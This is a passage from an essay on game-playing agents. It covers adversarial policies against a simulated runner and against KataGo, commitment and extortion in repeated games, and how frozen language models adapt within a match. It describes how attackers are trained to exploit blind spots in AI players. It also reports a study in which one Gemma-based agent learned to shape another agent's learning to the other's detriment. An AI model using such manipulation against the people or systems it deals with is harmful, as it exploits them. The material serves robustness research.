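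Against an opponent whose policy is fixed, extra information can't hurt a player who uses it well. Seeing the attacker must therefore have led the runner to make worse moves. This alone doesn't prove that the runner had a blind spot. A rock-paper-scissors player who always plays whatever would have beaten the opponent's last throw would also do better blindfolded if the opponent had learned to exploit that habit. But the blindfold would only let that player break even, whereas the masked runner nearly always won. Running on was evidently a winning plan against this attacker, and seeing the attacker's body disrupted it.

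The four tests add some support but can't settle the question. The runner already chose its movements partly at random, which didn't protect it. The attacker couldn't see the runner's next move, although 20 million time steps of practice may have taught it how the runner tended to react. The runner acted without searching ahead, and it was the only one trained for this game, so Gleave and colleagues couldn't try the attack on another. They also used the same attacker against the runner with and without the mask, and a new attacker trained against the masked runner might have done much better than 1%.

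The best responses in the table also form a cycle. The attacker is the better blocker against the runner that sees, but the runner does better against the attacker by wearing the mask. The ordinary blocker is the better blocker against the masked runner, but the runner does better against the ordinary blocker by seeing. As in matching pennies, the runner can protect itself by choosing at random. If it had a 34% chance of putting on the mask before each game, either blocker would win about 57% of games.

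Randomness helps here because the runner would mix two ways of judging the situation, only one of which has the blind spot, whereas Bob was mixing moves based on the same faulty judgement. The 57% is not guaranteed, because a new attacker could train against the mixture.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker then won at least as often as the old one, but by lying down and tripping the runner. Because the new attack relied on contact, the training seems to have largely corrected the original misjudgement and left a different weakness.

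### Cyclic groups in Go

In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point. The attack on KataGo leads it to build a group that forms a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and fills the empty points touching it until it can capture the whole group. Wang and colleagues found that recolouring a single stone could break the loop without changing which groups were safe or which move was best. This change greatly altered the evaluations of many versions of KataGo, which suggests that the loop caused the error.

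The tests also point to a blind spot. The attacking program predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search ahead, so some predictions were wrong. It still won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without any software. Without further training, the attacking program also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two separately trained programs that even the best people almost never beat. Nobody tested how much extra randomness would help, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked versions that already chose their moves with a little randomness. Their new cyclic attacks beat both the retrained versions of KataGo and a program they had built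 on a different kind of neural network. To people, the new loops looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against, so the repairs had taught the programs to handle particular shapes rather than loops in general.

Self-play can leave such errors in place because the program rarely reaches the positions that would expose them. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess. A network rated one position as almost exactly even (0.004 on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win), when its true value was about −0.82. The usual search avoided this position, so training could not correct the rating. The proposed method steers practice games towards such positions, which could improve the next version of a program but would not help the current one during a match.

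### What adapting during a match would require

To overcome a blind spot during play, a player has to notice that its own evaluation is wrong and have another way to evaluate the position.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of a game and collapsed only about one move before its group was captured. In a sample of games that Wang and colleagues analysed, the last chance to save the group came about six moves before the capture on average, or about eight when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. A player who remembered the game and changed only the move at which the estimate collapsed would therefore lose again.

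A program could detect the problem more easily over several games. If its estimate of a 99% chance of winning is accurate, it should lose both games in only about one of every 10,000 pairs played from such positions. A program that tracked these losses would soon have good evidence that its evaluations were unreliable. KataGo keeps no such record, and even if it did, the record wouldn't show which group on the board it had misjudged.

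One way to check whether KataGo misjudged a position is to have it search more. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost while examining 1,600 positions per move, and returned to the last point in each where it could still have won. When it examined 500,000 positions, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But attackers that trained against deeper searches learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from their games against a version of KataGo that examined a million positions per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after examining a billion.

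An exact solver doesn't have to rely on a network's judgement. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems on the full-size board for which programs had proved whether a group could survive. A Go program could in principle use such a solver during a game, but these solvers handle one local problem at a time, so the program would first have to identify which group to check.

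The program may already contain a better evaluation than the one it uses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines the network of Leela, a strong chess program, on puzzles where its inner layers favoured the solution but its final layer rejected it. The rejection seems to come from general preferences that work well in ordinary games. The full program found these solutions with enough search, but it needed more search than it would have using the suggestions of the second-to-last layer.

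A smaller network can correctly evaluate positions that a larger one misjudges. In an earlier attack, Wang and colleagues' program got a version of KataGo that played without search to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. After its last move, KataGo predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly because it had trained on games like these.

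A person who sees the cyclic trick once can usually meet both requirements. They learn from the demonstration what to look for, and they already know how to count the empty points around a group of any shape. Tseng and colleagues explain that even an amateur can virtually always capture the stones inside the loop before the opponent captures the loop.

KataGo learned much more slowly. After five months of training that included hand-picked cyclic positions, it won all 50 test games against the original attacker. The attacker then trained further and won 47% of games against that version of KataGo, still by capturing cyclic groups.

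The comparison is slightly unfair, because somebody has told the person where the danger is. Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if an ordinary skilled person could never reliably get a much better result by taking over for some moves. In their definition, an all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person doesn't have to notice the problem unaided. An unwarned amateur might miss the trap too, and people surely have blind spots that one demonstration wouldn't fix.

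Switching to another program is a cruder way to adapt. The original attacker rarely beat Leela Zero, so a player who changed from KataGo to Leela Zero after a loss would probably win most of the remaining games. Switching would work less well against a person who understood the trick, since the Go expert in Wang and colleagues' study beat both programs.

### Blind spots and cycles

These defeats partly support the claim that cycles come from fixed policies, because each side lost after it stopped changing. The original attacker needed about a million training games, all against versions of KataGo that did not change in response, and retraining KataGo later made that attacker almost useless. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources.

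Frozen versions also formed a new cycle. The original attacker beats the unrepaired KataGo. After nine rounds of repair, KataGo reliably beat the original attacker but lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired version. The repairs had made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, much as the mask had weakened the runner.

Each repaired version of KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers, though, and the attackers could beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. That looks more like an arms race than a dynamic cycle, at least over nine rounds.

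Being fixed doesn't by itself explain KataGo's defeats, since a perfect policy would be fixed too. A fixed policy keeps whatever errors it has and gives attackers time to find them. Adaptation alone doesn't remove those errors, because a player that learns to be less predictable or to model its opponent better will keep losing if it still evaluates a doomed group as safe.

Ordinary matches between players may not reveal these errors. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an attacker trained to beat it. There was only one such training run per program, so the exact gap is uncertain. An attacker in a card game might also exploit predictable play as well as misjudgements.

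The original cycle between KataGo, the attacking program and human players could also disappear without any change to KataGo, because people can learn the trick. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR AI, says that amateurs have used it to beat such programs. If every human player learned to use it reliably, professionals would beat amateurs, amateurs would beat the attacking program, and all three would beat KataGo. The players would then form a ranking, with KataGo at the bottom.

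## When does a predictable player beat one that adapts?

Suppose Bob plays rock-paper-scissors by counting Ann's throws and playing whatever beats her most frequent one. When throws tie for most frequent, he expects rock if it is among them and paper otherwise. Ann knows this rule, so before the match she writes a script of scissors, paper, rock, repeated to the end. She follows it without looking at what Bob does:

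| Round | Ann's earlier rock, paper, scissors | Bob expects | Bob throws | Ann throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | Scissors | Rock | Paper |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | Rock | Paper | Scissors |

From round 4 the same three rounds repeat, so Ann wins every throw. Bob adapts and Ann doesn't, and he loses the whole match.

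Ann could write such a script against any opponent who never randomises. Bob's rule determines his first throw, so she writes down the throw that beats it. The rule and the first round determine his second throw, and she can continue like this to the end of the match. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses the same idea to prove that any learner that doesn't randomise can fail badly. In each round, an adversary gives zero points to the move the learner is about to make and one point to every other move. The learner never scores, although repeating one of the moves in every round would have earned at least half a point per round on average.

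Ann's script needs exact knowledge of Bob's rule. If he broke ties in the order scissors, paper, rock, she would lose, win and tie in turn, and break even. But an exploiter can often learn such details during play. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies exploiters who know the opponent's general method but not how the opponent breaks ties or which moves beat which. Against someone who always counters the last move, the exploiter can try each of the *n* moves, note the replies, and win every round after the first *n* + 1.

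Some adaptive rules lose to an opponent who hardly varies. Suppose Bob believes that Ann's least-used throw is "overdue" and plays whatever beats it. If Ann throws rock once and then paper every time, Bob keeps expecting scissors, so he throws rock and loses every round from the third onwards.

A counter like Bob, who adapts, can also be part of a cycle with two players who follow fixed scripts. Ann's original script beats Bob on every throw. Bob gains an average of two thirds of a point per throw against a player who repeats rock, rock, paper, and that player gains an average of a third of a point per throw against Ann's script.

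A defender who assigns guards based on where past attacks took place can have the same weakness. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a sequence of attacks in which such a defender makes the wrong choice in two rounds out of every six.

Bob can largely protect himself by randomising with a rule like Hedge, so in a zero-sum game a predictable player can't keep beating an opponent who learns well. But when the players' interests partly overlap, Ann can gain from being predictable even if Bob responds perfectly.

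### The advantage of committing first

In the following game, the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann earns one point more with Up than with Down. Bob knows this, so he plays Left, and Ann gets 2.

Now suppose Ann can commit, meaning she openly binds herself to a policy before Bob moves. Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. If she commits to Down, Bob's best response is Right, and she gets 3.

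She can do better still with a mixed strategy. If she plays Up with probability *p*, Bob earns an average of *p* from Left and 2(1 − *p*) from Right. Right is at least as good for him as long as *p* is no more than 2/3. Ann's average payoff is then

4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*,

which reaches 3 2/3 when *p* is 2/3.

When Ann plays Up exactly two thirds of the time, Bob earns the same from both moves, and she needs him to choose Right. Like many other works, *Pure or Unstable* defines the leader's best commitment by assuming that the follower makes this favourable choice. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) justifies the assumption by noting that a tiny change in the leader's odds can often bring the choice about. If Ann plays Up 66% of the time, Bob strictly prefers Right and she averages 3.66. But if she goes slightly too high, to 67%, Bob switches to Left and she averages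 1.67, which is less than she would get without commitment.

Bob must know Ann's odds but must not know her next move. If he saw each draw before choosing, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and Ann would average only 2 1/3 with the same odds.

Ann would lose this advantage if she kept adapting to Bob. Once he was playing Right, she would notice that Up earned more than Down and play Up more often. Bob would then go back to Left, and her payoff would return to 2. Commitment works here because she keeps playing Down even when Up would earn her more.

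In a zero-sum game, committing to the right mixed strategy earns no more than equilibrium, because the minimax theorem guarantees that each player's value is the same whoever announces first. For other two-player games, von Stengel and Zamir (*Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, 2010) proved that the leader's possible payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as those at equilibrium. This holds even for correlated equilibria, in which a trusted mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

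Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives a simple reason for the result. Ann can always commit to the mix she would use in her favourite equilibrium. Every move Bob would make in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if he breaks ties in her favour, she does at least as well as she would in the equilibrium.

The theorem doesn't mean that every commitment is useful, and announcing "always rock" is still a bad idea. Most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more players.

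Security planners use leader-follower games because attackers may watch the guards before choosing a target. Conitzer cites work on Los Angeles airport security and the US Coast Guard. If guards can't hide how often they patrol each place, they can still choose frequencies that work well against an attacker who knows those frequencies.

### Making a commitment credible

Bob will play Right only if he believes Ann's commitment to play Down. But once he has chosen Right, she could earn 4 instead of 3 by switching to Up. If she merely says that she will play Down, Bob expects her to break her word and plays Left.

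The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by giving up their freedom to concede, provided the other side knows they have done so. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's final offer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would walk away. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

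The game of chicken is a more dangerous example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight:

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees her do it, he gets 1 if he swerves and −10 if he doesn't. He swerves, and she gets 3. A driver who can still react is at a disadvantage against one who can't, because only the driver who can react can prevent the crash.

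### Extortion

A fixed policy can also gain more from an opponent as that opponent learns. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found policies that do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

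Call whatever a player earns above 1 point their surplus. Suppose Ann wants her average surplus to be three times Bob's. She can enforce this by remembering only the last round:

| Last round | Ann's surplus minus three times Bob's | Chance that Ann cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only Ann cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only Bob cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
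| Both defected | 0 | 0% |

Ann starts from 1 if she cooperated in the last round and from 0 if she defected, then adds the number in the middle column divided by 26.

Press and Dyson proved that this works with determinants, but there is a shorter way to see it:

1. Over a long match, Ann's average chance of cooperating in the next round must equal the share of rounds in which she has just cooperated, since both describe how often she cooperates.
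2. The amounts she adds must therefore average zero.
3. These amounts are proportional to the middle column, so that column must average zero too.
4. Ann's average surplus is therefore three times Bob's, whatever he does.

If Bob always defects, both players end up with 1 point per round. His best response is to cooperate every time, which earns him 1.91 and Ann 3.73. For every point he gains above 1, she gains three.

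A longer memory doesn't help Bob, and neither does changing his strategy quickly. Press and Dyson proved that against a player who considers only the last round, any strategy with a longer memory gets the same result as some strategy with a shorter one. They also simulated an opponent who kept making small changes that raised his own score, while Ann demanded five times his surplus. In every run, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and scored about 1.59 points to Ann's 3.94, though they did not prove that this always happens.

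If Bob realises that Ann might change her policy, he can resist by refusing to cooperate, which hurts both of them, until she demands less. But if Ann has fixed her policy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", he only loses points by resisting.

### People against extortionate programs

People do resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortionate, and the stronger of these was designed to gain three times the student's surplus. The other two were generous, designed to encourage cooperation but never to earn more than the student. The students did not know they were playing against a program.

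The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but they averaged only €0.192 and €0.208 per round. The generous programs averaged €0.235 and €0.237. Students cooperated with the extortionate programs in 34% of rounds and with the generous ones in 68%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated.

This refusal was a costly punishment. When students reduced their cooperation with the stronger extortioner by ten percentage points, they lost about €0.011 per round and the program lost €0.029. Punishing a person might have been worth the money, because the person might have started to behave better. The program couldn't change, so the students gained nothing in the game by punishing it.

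Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether students would give in to extortion if they knew they were facing a computer and had more time to learn. They assigned 256 students to eight conditions, using the stronger extortionate program and the stronger generous one. When students knew they were facing a computer and played 500 rounds, extortion averaged 2.94 points per round and generosity 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, extortion averaged 3.13, slightly more than steady mutual cooperation would have earned. Extortion did not outscore generosity when students had only the longer match or only the information.

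This fits Press and Dyson's argument, since it makes little sense to punish an opponent who won't respond. But the students may have cared less about being treated unfairly by a machine. The researchers told them they were playing a computer, but not that its policy was fixed, so the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Human extortioners have had mixed success. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to get more than their partners in repeated dilemmas. They succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, and in other games their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less than generous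 players until the experimenters added a €10 bonus.

### Getting more from a learning algorithm

Unlike a student, a learning algorithm doesn't punish unfairness unless someone designs it to. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) worked out how much a player who knows a low-regret learner's payoffs can earn against it.

Under mild assumptions, the player can always get almost the full value of commitment without announcing a strategy, by playing it consistently over many rounds. In the game with Up and Down, Ann can play Up 66% of the time in every round. Bob's algorithm then shifts to Right, which gives him a higher payoff, and Ann soon averages close to 3.66.

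With more than one learner, the leader can earn less than the value of commitment. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners.

Against some learners, Ann can get more than the value of commitment by changing her policy once, at a time she has planned in advance. The weakness affects mean-based learners, which nearly always play whichever move has earned the most in total so far. Hedge is one of them. Deng, Schneider and Sivan's example looks like this, with 0.01 standing in for a very small payoff:

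| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Ann wants to play Bottom while Bob plays Right. But if she commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, Bob prefers Middle and she gets −2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she averages at most 0 whatever he does. So the best she can get by committing to one mix is 0.

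Instead, in a match of 1,000 rounds, she plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. Here is what each of Bob's moves would have earned in total by various points:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half, Left has the best record, so Bob plays it and Ann gets 0. After Ann switches to Bottom, Left's small lead disappears within five rounds. Middle would now earn Bob a point every round, but its total is still far below zero because of the first half. A mean-based learner therefore plays Right for almost all of the second half, and Ann earns 2 points each time. Over the match, she averages about 1 point per round without needing to look at Bob's moves.

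Bob has no regret by the usual measure, because no single move, played for the whole match, would have earned him more. But in the rounds when he played Right, he could have earned nearly 500 points by playing Middle instead. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by calculating, separately for each move, how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of it with another move.

Ann can't get more than the value of commitment from a learner with low swap regret. The same limit holds for any low-regret learner that has only two moves or plays a game where the payoffs always add up to the same number. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can get significantly more than the value of commitment.

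Bob can use this defence in practice because, as Hartline explains, a known method converts any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. But the defence only stops Ann from earning more than the value of commitment. She can still lead by choosing the policy that Bob has to adapt to.

### Language models that shape their opponents

In opponent shaping, a player learns to influence how another player learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with about two billion parameters. The copies played repeated games in episodes of 20 rounds.

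The ordinary learner saw only the last round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw running counts of all the outcomes so far, and updated its weights only after five episodes. It could therefore learn which behaviour now would lead its opponent to learn something useful to it later. These are the average payoffs per round in 100 games after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
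|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated less and less while its opponent kept cooperating. Learning left the opponent worse off than a fixed policy of always defecting, which would have guaranteed it at least 1 point per round. In chicken, the shaper soon swerved only rarely, and its opponent learned to swerve. When two ordinary learners played each other, one also ended up swerving while the other went straight, but which one swerved varied from run to run.

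In matching pennies, the shaper won nearly every round because its opponent had learned to play predictably. The opponent could have broken even by flipping a coin. In theory, commitment gains nothing in a zero-sum game, but that holds only against learners with low regret, and this opponent evidently wasn't one.

In the stag hunt, both players earn the most if they hunt a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper consistently led its opponent to hunt the stag. In another test, the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation. Its opponent then learned to cooperate too, and earned 2.86 points per round instead of 1.

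The shaper's extra information doesn't fully explain these results, because an ordinary learner given a summary of the current episode still failed to shape its opponent. This fits theoretical work by Hilbe and colleagues, in which extortion succeeds when extortioners never change or change more slowly than their partners.

However, the study used only one small model and games with two moves, and the players couldn't talk. The opponent changed its weights only between episodes and had little memory within them. A model that could detect the manipulation during a game might be much harder to shape.

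### When both sides commit

A commitment works only if the other side knows about it in time to respond and believes it will last. The other side must also act in its own interest, which many of the students facing extortion didn't do. And the two sides must share an interest, such as avoiding a crash. A released version of KataGo is about as committed as a player can be, but it gains nothing from that commitment because Go is zero-sum.

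Commitment also works only if the other side hasn't already committed. If Schelling's buyer has bet that he won't pay more than $16,000 and the seller has bet that she won't accept less than $18,000, there is no sale, though both would have gained from one. Two extortioners playing each other end up defecting forever and get 1 point each per round. In chicken, if both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels, they will crash.

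The risk is greatest when the players commit at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability *c* that Bob has already committed to going straight, and that they will both swerve if neither commits. Committing earns her 3(1 − *c*) − 10*c* on average. If she keeps her steering wheel, she can still swerve when necessary, and averages 2(1 − *c*) + *c*. Committing is better only if *c* is less than one in twelve. If a crash cost 100 points instead of 10, *c* would have to be less than about one in a hundred.

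## Is a language model with frozen weights a fixed player or an adaptive one?

A chatbot that keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors to a simple pattern may adapt to the pattern during the match and start to win. If the same person plays the same pattern in a new chat the next day, the chatbot will probably lose the early rounds again, because it kept nothing from the first match.

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay the same between releases. During a match, only the text that the model reads before each move changes. That is enough to make the model an adaptive player in the sense used here, because its moves can depend on what its current opponent has done. Several experiments from 2026 tested how well such models adapt.

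### How a frozen model can learn during a match

A language model uses its weights and the text so far to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Developers freeze the weights when they release the model, but the text grows with every round of the game.

Suppose Ann uses a language model to choose her throws against Bob, and each time her program sends it the rules and a list of all earlier throws. When the list is empty, the model may favour rock. Later, the list shows that Bob has followed rock with paper all eight times, and that he has just thrown rock. The same weights can now give scissors a high probability. This is in-context adaptation, a change in the model's behaviour caused by the text it has been given in the current session.

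Researchers understand part of the mechanism. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work that connects in-context learning to induction heads. These parts of the network look for an earlier occurrence of the latest words in the text and raise the odds of whatever followed them. Iocaine Powder, whose code was also fixed, searched its match history in much the same way.

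If no one has told Ann's program to save the list, the program discards it when the session ends. The next session then starts with the same weights and an empty list, so the model has the same opening odds as before.

A model can also have the record and hardly use it. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play 150 rounds of the inspection game. The player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee's best choice depends on what the employer is about to do, and the program adjusts to the employee. Some models also received an instruction to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

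| Player | Rounds in which the player switched | Average payoff (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | 0.4% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek, told to predict first | 39% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.1, told to predict first | 70% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.53 |

Without the extra instruction, DeepSeek shirked in almost every round, which is close to a fixed policy. Adding the instruction made it switch often, with no change to its weights. Its predictions about the employer were no better than chance, so it probably earned more because it had become harder to predict. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance.

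### Longer records and worse answers

If a model learns from the record, a longer record should help. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this with seven model configurations, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and two modes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each read a record of rock-paper-scissors between two programs and had to pick each program's strategy from a list. Some programs chose their throws with fixed odds, while others followed a rule, such as a set response to each throw the opponent might have just made.

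Going from 100 rounds to 1,000 did not improve the models' answers and often made them worse. All seven models became less accurate at identifying the programs with fixed odds. A standard statistical method, which picks the strategy under which the record is most likely, was right every time at every length, so the record contained enough evidence and the models failed to extract it.

In another test, the models saw the true record and had to give only the next throw. DeepSeek's reasoning mode was right 93% of the time, GPT-5 83%, GPT-5-mini 54% and DeepSeek's ordinary mode 53%.

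Tools could remove much of this weakness. A model that can write and run code could count a thousand throws with a short program instead of reading through them. Its weights would still be frozen and it would still have to decide what to count, but its predictions would come from the program. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Three hundred rounds against fifteen bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had played rock-paper-scissors in an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul. Each match had 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beat the opponent's previous throw. The other eight looked for habits in the opponent's throws and countered them, like the bots that had beaten many of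 Brockbank and Vul's students. Each model played every bot 20 times.

Against the seven bots with fixed rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. The models found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. No player learned to exploit the most complex of these bots. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model that anyone can download, won less often as the match went on. The researchers suspect that it had trouble using a long record, which would fit the results on identifying strategies.

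To describe how each kind of player behaved, they used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs. Here it searched for short programs that predicted the players' throws. The best simple programs all estimated what the opponent would do next, but they kept records of different sizes:

| Player | What the fitted program counted | Result against the two hardest adaptive bots |
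|---|---|---|
| People | The opponent's throws (3 numbers) | Worse than random play |
| GPT OSS 120B | The opponent's throws (3 numbers) | Worse than random play |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | The opponent's throws after each throw (9 numbers) | Slightly better than random play |
| GPT-5.1 | The opponent's throws after each pair of throws (27 numbers) | Slightly better than random play |

None of the programs accounted for an opponent who was also modelling the player. In terms of level-k reasoning, both people and AIs were at level 1.

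That limitation matters against bots that adapt. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) studies strategies that become less effective with use, using one of Brockbank and Vul's simplest bots, which counts only how often the player uses each of three habits. Each time the player uses one of these habits, the bot becomes more likely to predict it, so the habit's chance of winning the next round can only stay the same or fall. A player who looks only for patterns in the bot's throws will keep finding that the patterns have changed, because the player's own throws are changing them.

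Gemini and GPT-5.1 therefore adapted well enough to avoid being beaten by the hardest bots, but gained little more than they would have by throwing at random. The models may sometimes have reasoned more deeply than the fitted programs suggest. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one, and this choice could leave out occasional deeper reasoning. The programs also describe only the models' throws, not the calculations inside the networks.

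### Did GPT-5 reason more deeply than people?

Sohail and colleagues' results for rock-paper-scissors seem to conflict with the claim that models stay at level 1. Their bots reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2, and each match had 40 rounds. GPT-5 was shown only the ten most recent rounds, yet it scored more than people did against all three bots. Its score rose by about 2.3 points per match with each added level of bot reasoning, while people's scores fell by about 1.3 points and DeepSeek's by about 9.3.

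The researchers compared six mathematical models of how players choose. A model in which the player reasons through several levels fitted GPT-5's choices best. Estimates from another model, which tracks the player's changing beliefs about the opponent, suggested that GPT-5 usually settled one level above each bot, as it should. People did this clearly against the level-0 bot, but not against the level-2 bot.

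But a player may not need to reason about a level-2 bot's beliefs to beat it. The bot's throws follow from recent play, so a player could also learn which throw tends to come after which sequence. A program like the one that fitted GPT-5.1 would do this, but the six models don't appear to have included one. GPT-5 may have reasoned at several levels, or it may have been very good at spotting sequences.

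People were also at a disadvantage because they had three seconds per throw and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models had the last ten rounds in the prompt. The human players thought they were playing another person.

### Using a belief is easier than finding one

A more direct way to test whether a model understands its opponent is to use an opponent whose beliefs are known exactly. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, did this with a hide-and-seek game that works like matching pennies. The hider and the seeker each choose one of two places, and the seeker wins a point from the hider if their choices match. The opponents were programs that updated their beliefs by known rules, so the researchers could look up what an opponent expected the model to do in each round.

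Suppose GPT-5.4 is hiding from Bob, and Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that it will hide on the left. He will probably look left, so GPT-5.4 should hide on the right. In one test, GPT-5.4 read records of earlier rounds and chose its next move in 54 situations. Using its own estimate of the opponent's belief, it made the better choice in 36 (67%). When the researchers told it the opponent's actual belief, it did so in 52 (96%).

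As the example shows, this task is so easy given the correct belief that a one-line program could finish it. GPT-5.4's poor estimates of the belief itself are more revealing. In a larger test with 216 situations, they were typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 for always answering 50%.

Complicated arithmetic doesn't explain the failure, because GPT-5.4 calculated the opponent's odds almost perfectly in 52 of 54 situations when it was given the exact rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs. The record was also long enough to be useful. A small predictor trained on similar games forecast the opponent's moves with a typical error of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4. The comparison favours the predictor, which had already learned how these particular opponents behave. But a player who meets an unfamiliar opponent has only the record to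 go on, as GPT-5.4 did.

In a pilot of only six matches, letting the model keep its own notes from round to round gave no consistent improvement. In live play without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored about nine points more per 50-round match as a hider when it had to write down the opponent's likely strategy and next move before choosing. As a seeker it gained less than two points, which could be chance.

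A player can also improve without understanding its opponent better. With two places to choose from, any forecast above 50% leads to the same choice, so a player can win often with poor estimates. Xie and colleagues conclude that success in a game like this shows that a model adapts, but is not enough to show that it tracks what its opponent believes.

### Simulating the opponent

Negotiation is closer to an open-ended conflict, because the players can say anything and share an interest in reaching a deal. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargain over the same item 20 times. The seller's cost was 43, the buyer's budget was 63, and each side knew only its own figure. Both could read the full record of their earlier negotiations. The paper tested 49 combinations of instructions, such as telling one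 side to be cunning and the other to be fair. In most combinations, an agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

They then made the agent use the record more deliberately:

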